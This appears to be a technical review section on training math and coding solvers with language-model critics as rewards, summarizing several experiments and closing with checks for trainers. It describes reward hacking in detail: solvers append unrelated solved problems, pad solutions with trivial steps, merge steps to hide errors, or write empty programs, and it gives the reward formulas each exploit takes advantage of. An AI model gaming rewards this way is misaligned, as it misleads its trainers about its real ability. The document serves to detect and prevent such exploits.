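Voting over 16 checks raised the critic's ProcessBench F1 only from 63.9 to 67.5, probably because checks by one model share many of their mistakes. If the checks were independent and each judged a step correctly 80% of the time, the majority would be right 99% of the time. Showing the checker the right answer gave an F1 of 66.4. Rahman and colleagues conclude that their labels are better than labels made with an answer key, but they apparently compared 16 checks without the answer to one check with it.

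The critic's verdict then served as the only reward for training a solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The next table compares three kinds of critic against an answer key. The last column covers the three benchmarks tracked during training.

| Source of the reward | Critic's ProcessBench F1 | Solver accuracy, six benchmarks (%) | Solver accuracy, three benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 34.5 | 29.7 |
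| Critic that gives only a verdict | not reported | not reported | 33.5 |
| Critic that labels steps without reasons | 67.5 | 44.1 | 34.0 |
| Critic that labels steps and gives reasons | 65.7 | 47.4 | 41.1 |
| Answer key | – | 43.9 | 38.0 |

The critic whose F1 was 1.8 points lower worked better as a reward for training the solver, by 3 points on one measure and 7 on the other. An F1 difference this small is therefore a poor basis for choosing a critic to train a solver.

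Surprisingly, a solver trained with a critic outperformed one trained with the answer key. In the six-benchmark results, it led by only one problem out of 30 on each of the two AIME competitions. The lead was larger when scores were averaged over 16 attempts per problem (26.7% against 22.7% for 2024, and 22.7% against 15.8% for 2025), but it may still partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

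Voting worked for making labels in advance, but it failed as a reward during training. When the team rewarded the solver for agreeing with the most common answer among its own 16 solutions, accuracy was at first similar to that of the answer-key run. It collapsed after 150 steps, when the solver had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Labels made in advance avoid this problem because the solver can't change the votes behind them.

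### Appended problems, padding and merged steps

The solver's first exploit, which did not require step scores, was to attempt the assigned problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, the task was to find how many minutes a walk takes. The solver answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a matrix by −1/2, and the critic gave it full reward. With either of the critics that label steps, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell almost to zero. With the verdict-only critic, the same collapse did not happen until about training step 400.

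The remedy was a format rule that a program can check. A solution gets no reward unless it has exactly one answer section and one boxed answer, with no text after the answer. The accuracies in the table above come from runs with this rule.

The second exploit, step inflation, appeared when the team added step scores to the reward:

r = 0.4 × (steps marked valid / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict,

where the verdict is 1 or 0. If the critic accepts only steps 0 and 1 of the cosine solution that ends in 28, the solution earns 0.4 × 2/5 = 0.16. Adding 15 trivial but true steps, such as "568 is greater than 360", raises this to 0.4 × 17/20 = 0.34 without fixing anything.

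Padding can matter on hard problems, even though an accepted solution still earns at least 0.6. The critic may reject every solution in the group, and then only the step scores differ. The team's GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so if half of the group earns 0.16 and half earns 0.34, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half of the solutions were right and half wrong.

In one of the team's examples, the solver reached the right answer in 19 solution steps at training step 80. By training step 270, it took 39 solution steps for the same problem, several of which only restated the question. This reward gave the lowest solver accuracy of the four that the team tried.

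Step reduction, the third exploit, came from a reward borrowed from *RL Tango*. Each step gets +1/K if the critic marks it valid and −1/K if not, where K is the number of steps in the solution. A solution with five valid steps gets 0.2 for each, and a solution with one valid step gets 1, so their totals are equal. But the method compares each step's reward with the average over all steps in the group. In a group of just these two solutions, that average is 0.33, which is above the reward for every step of the longer solution and far below the reward for the single step. After summing over the steps and dividing by the standard deviation, the opening words of the five-step solution get an advantage of about −2.2, and those of the one-step solution get about +2.2.

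Merging steps can also hide errors. Rahman and colleagues found that when a solver put its whole solution into one step, the critic typically approved the first part of it. If the cosine solution has five steps and the critic approves the first two but rejects the last three, it scores (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2. The same solution written as one step could score 1 because its opening remark about the period of the cosine is true.

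The best reward, which scored 44.0% on the three benchmarks, uses step labels only to decide which steps the verdict applies to. Training reinforces only the valid steps of an accepted solution and discourages only the invalid steps of a rejected one. This reward also led to padding at first, because the critic found few errors in very long solutions, so rejected solutions received almost no penalty. The team credits "step penalties" with preventing both padding and merging, but gives no formula for them.

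Rewarding the verdict alone scored 41.1%. The best use of step scores added 3 points, and every use of them needed a safeguard against the solver changing the number of steps. Trainers should therefore start with the verdict and the format rule. If they add step scores, a program or another model should divide the solution into steps so that the solver can't choose the number. The solver could then no longer merge steps, but it could still pad its text.

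### Training the critic and the solver together

A fixed critic becomes outdated as the solver changes. *RL Tango* updates both, with one critic update for every three solver updates. The critic learns from outcome reward, as in TIPS, plus a smaller reward for format. The solver's rewards come from both the answer key and the critic's step scores.

The step scores have little influence. With GRPO, their weight starts at 0.1 and decays towards 0.001, partly to reduce the risk that the solver exploits them later in training. The low weight may be why the paper reports no collapse into one-step solutions. Rahman and colleagues did see this collapse when they used the same step scores at a constant weight of 0.2 and no answer key.

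After 200 updates, the solver trained with the critic averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer key alone. It needed 60 updates to match the accuracy that plain GRPO reached in 200. These comparisons don't count the compute used by the critic.

A smaller experiment shows why updating both models matters. The task was to join the last letters of a list of words, and a program can label every step of it. When the team froze the solver, the critic soon stopped improving. When they froze the critic, the solver made no progress for 20 training steps. It recovered as the weight of the step scores fell, but finished below a solver trained with no critic. An inaccurate critic can therefore be worse than no critic, even when the reward also uses an answer key.

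Joint training can correct a critic's mistakes only where the answer key reveals them. If the solver learns to reach right answers through invalid steps, then to correct the critic, the trainer would need process labels on some of the solver's latest solutions.

A different problem arises when one model is both solver and critic. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write computer programs and to judge pairs of its own programs. The training objective adds the solver's score to the critic's. They warn that the solver may start writing empty or trivially wrong programs because these are easy to judge.

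Suppose the model solves 10% of the problems, and as a critic earns an average of 0.7 on normal programs and 1 on empty ones. If the solving and critic rewards are weighted equally, the model's total reward is 0.8 when it writes normal programs and 1 when it writes empty ones. The team trains the critic only on pairs with at least one correct program, so two empty programs earn the critic nothing and the total for writing them falls to 0.

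Singh and colleagues don't report how often the drift occurred without the rule. But Yang and colleagues saw a similar failure in mathematics, described earlier, when their model learned to write wrong solutions and reject them all. For a critic that judges one solution at a time, the equivalent rule would be to train it only on problems where the current group contains a right solution. This would also remove the hardest problems from its training, so the trainer may need to use a stronger model to supply solutions to them.

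The critic in *V1* gives each program a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, so it could earn half of the reward every time by always answering 0.5. To prevent this, *V1* adds a rule that rewards only scores within 0.2 of the truth.

With both rules, joint training raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points on three programming benchmarks, compared with training the solver alone. Judging programs that the starting model wrote in advance worked less well than judging current ones. None of this joint training was on mathematics.

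### What different checker errors do to training

Exploits are easier to study when the true reward is known, as in the access-control experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues described earlier. The model explains each decision by naming which of the request's ten features caused it, and a program finds the true reasons by checking all 124,416 possible requests. The true score is an F1 that falls if the model omits a reason or names a feature that did not cause the decision.

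The team trained the model with several faulty checkers and also scored every explanation with the exact checker. Before training, they measured each checker's ranking error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. Where there are two final scores, they come from separate runs.

| Checker used as the reward | Ranking error (%) | True score after training |
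|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 50 | 0.714 |
| Lenient: accepts any set of features that settles the decision | 21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Lenient: ignores superfluous features | 13 | 0.692 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 4 | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 31 | 0.641 |

The model started at 0.731, and the outcome-only checker taught it almost nothing, as noted earlier.

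Training with the lenient checkers led the model to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. In one late explanation, it cited eight features when only three mattered. The first lenient checker would give this explanation full marks, but its true F1 is 0.55, with a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1. By the end of training, that checker's average score was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667.

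Random errors did little harm at 5% per feature. At 15%, with ten features, 80% of the evaluations contain at least one error. The two higher rates left the model clearly below its starting score. Arunkumar and colleagues describe noise as diluting the signal, but dilution alone would have left the model near that score.

They also conclude that leniency does 2.3 times as much damage as strictness for the same ranking error, but only after adjusting for training steps in which all the rewards were equal. In the unadjusted results, the lenient checker with a ranking error of 13% did about as much damage as random noise with 14%. When the team repeated the experiment with other software and models, the first lenient checker again did damage in all ten runs, seven of them clearly, but the damage was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. Ranking error is therefore better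 for comparing checkers than for predicting how much harm one will do.

A language model can be an adequate checker. Training with one judge that was slightly strict and had a 9% ranking error brought the model to 0.865, equal to the result with the exact checker.

The general pattern probably carries over to mathematics, since Rahman and colleagues saw padding there too, but the numbers are unlikely to. An explanation of an access decision is a short list drawn from ten known features, whereas a proof can go wrong in countless ways, and no program can list the true reasons it is wrong. The largest model trained also had only 4 billion parameters.

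Arunkumar and colleagues also cite two studies closer to mathematics. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic checker errors in arithmetic led to anything from slower learning to collapse, and that the overall error rate did not predict which. On GSM8K, Mitsuhashi and colleagues found random false rejections more harmful than random false acceptances. The warning about leniency can still hold, because a solver can learn a mistake that the critic always accepts, whereas random acceptances give it nothing consistent to learn.

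### Step credit with and without an answer key

On hard problems, an answer key often gives a solver no training signal, because every solution in its group of attempts is wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tests whether credit for valid early steps can help. Its judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that returns probabilities without writing a critique, so the results are indirect evidence about critics that do write one. One probability, r, is the chance that the final answer is right. The others give, for each step, the chance that the first error is there, and the chance that there is no error.

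From these the paper computes a solution's progress, the expected share of steps before the first error. If the judge is certain that step 2 of the cosine solution is the first error, two of the five steps come before it, and progress is 0.4. The two rewards are:

- with an answer key: 1 for a right answer, otherwise 0.5 × progress;
- without one: r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress.

The cosine solution would earn 0.2 with the key. Without the key, the solution would earn 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 if the judge gave the answer 28 a 30% chance of being right.

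The solver, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The table gives its accuracy on MATH-500.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2 |
| Judge's probabilities and step credit, no answer key | 74.1 |
| Answer key | 75.3 |
| Answer key and step credit | 75.7 |

Neither difference from the answer-key run is statistically significant, so the benefit of step credit remains unproven. Training without the key went worse because the judge was overconfident. On average, it gave solutions a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than with the answer key, which gives 1 and 0.

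The same judge did much better on a broader set of problems. In a separate 100-step run with r as the only reward, the solver reached 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when rewarded using the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards. The judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the solver's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the solver was exploiting the judge.

Step credit could still reward padding. If the solver put 15 trivial steps before the error in the cosine solution, progress would rise from 0.4 to 0.85. This didn't happen in the run that combined the key with step credit, where longer solutions tended to earn less partial credit. But 50 training steps may be too few to tell, since the padding Rahman and colleagues illustrate developed between training steps 80 and 270.

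### Checks before using a critic as a reward

The cheapest check is to try the known exploits by hand. A trainer can take a hundred flawed solutions, alter each one as follows and compute the full reward before and after:

| Change to the solution | What should happen | Where the problem arose |
|---|---|---|
| Add ten trivial true steps | the reward does not rise | *SPARK*, step inflation |
| Merge all steps into one | the reward does not rise | *SPARK*, step reduction |
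| Append a different, solved problem | the reward is 0 | *SPARK*, runs without the format rule |
| Delete everything but the headings | the reward is 0, and the critic does not train on it | *V1*, empty solutions |

The trainer should also measure how often the critic ranks a wrong solution above a right one to the same problem. The solutions should come from the solver being trained, because GRPO will compare that solver's solutions with one another. The experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues suggests checking the direction of the critic's mistakes too. If most of them come from accepting one kind of flaw, the solver can exploit that flaw even when the critic makes few mistakes overall.

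The critic needs a separate test on hard problems, since the judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* became overconfident on them. The paper suggests recalibrating on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems. For a critic that returns only verdicts, the equivalent is to check how often it accepts wrong solutions to problems the solver rarely gets right.

The next step is a pilot run on problems that have an answer key, even if the critic is meant for problems without one. The critic supplies the reward, and the key is used only to measure the solver's accuracy. If the critic's average reward rises while accuracy doesn't, the solver is exploiting the critic. Comparing the pilot with two more runs, one rewarded using the key and one rewarded at random, shows how much of any accuracy gain is due to the critic. The random run is included because some Qwen models improve at mathematics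 even with random rewards.

During the pilot, the trainer should also record the number of steps per solution and the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. A steady change in the number of steps suggests that the solver is padding or merging them. When the share of groups with equal rewards is high, the solver is learning little, as in the outcome-only run on access decisions. Someone should read a sample of solutions with right answers to look for flawed derivations that the critic accepts.

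The results from *RL Tango* are a reason to repeat the ranking test as the solver improves, and to retrain the critic on recent solutions if its error rises. The pilot also has to be long enough, since a run of 300 steps would have missed the collapse of the verdict-only critic in *SPARK*. A trainer who plans 1,000 steps should record accuracy against the answer key throughout and keep checkpoints from before any decline.
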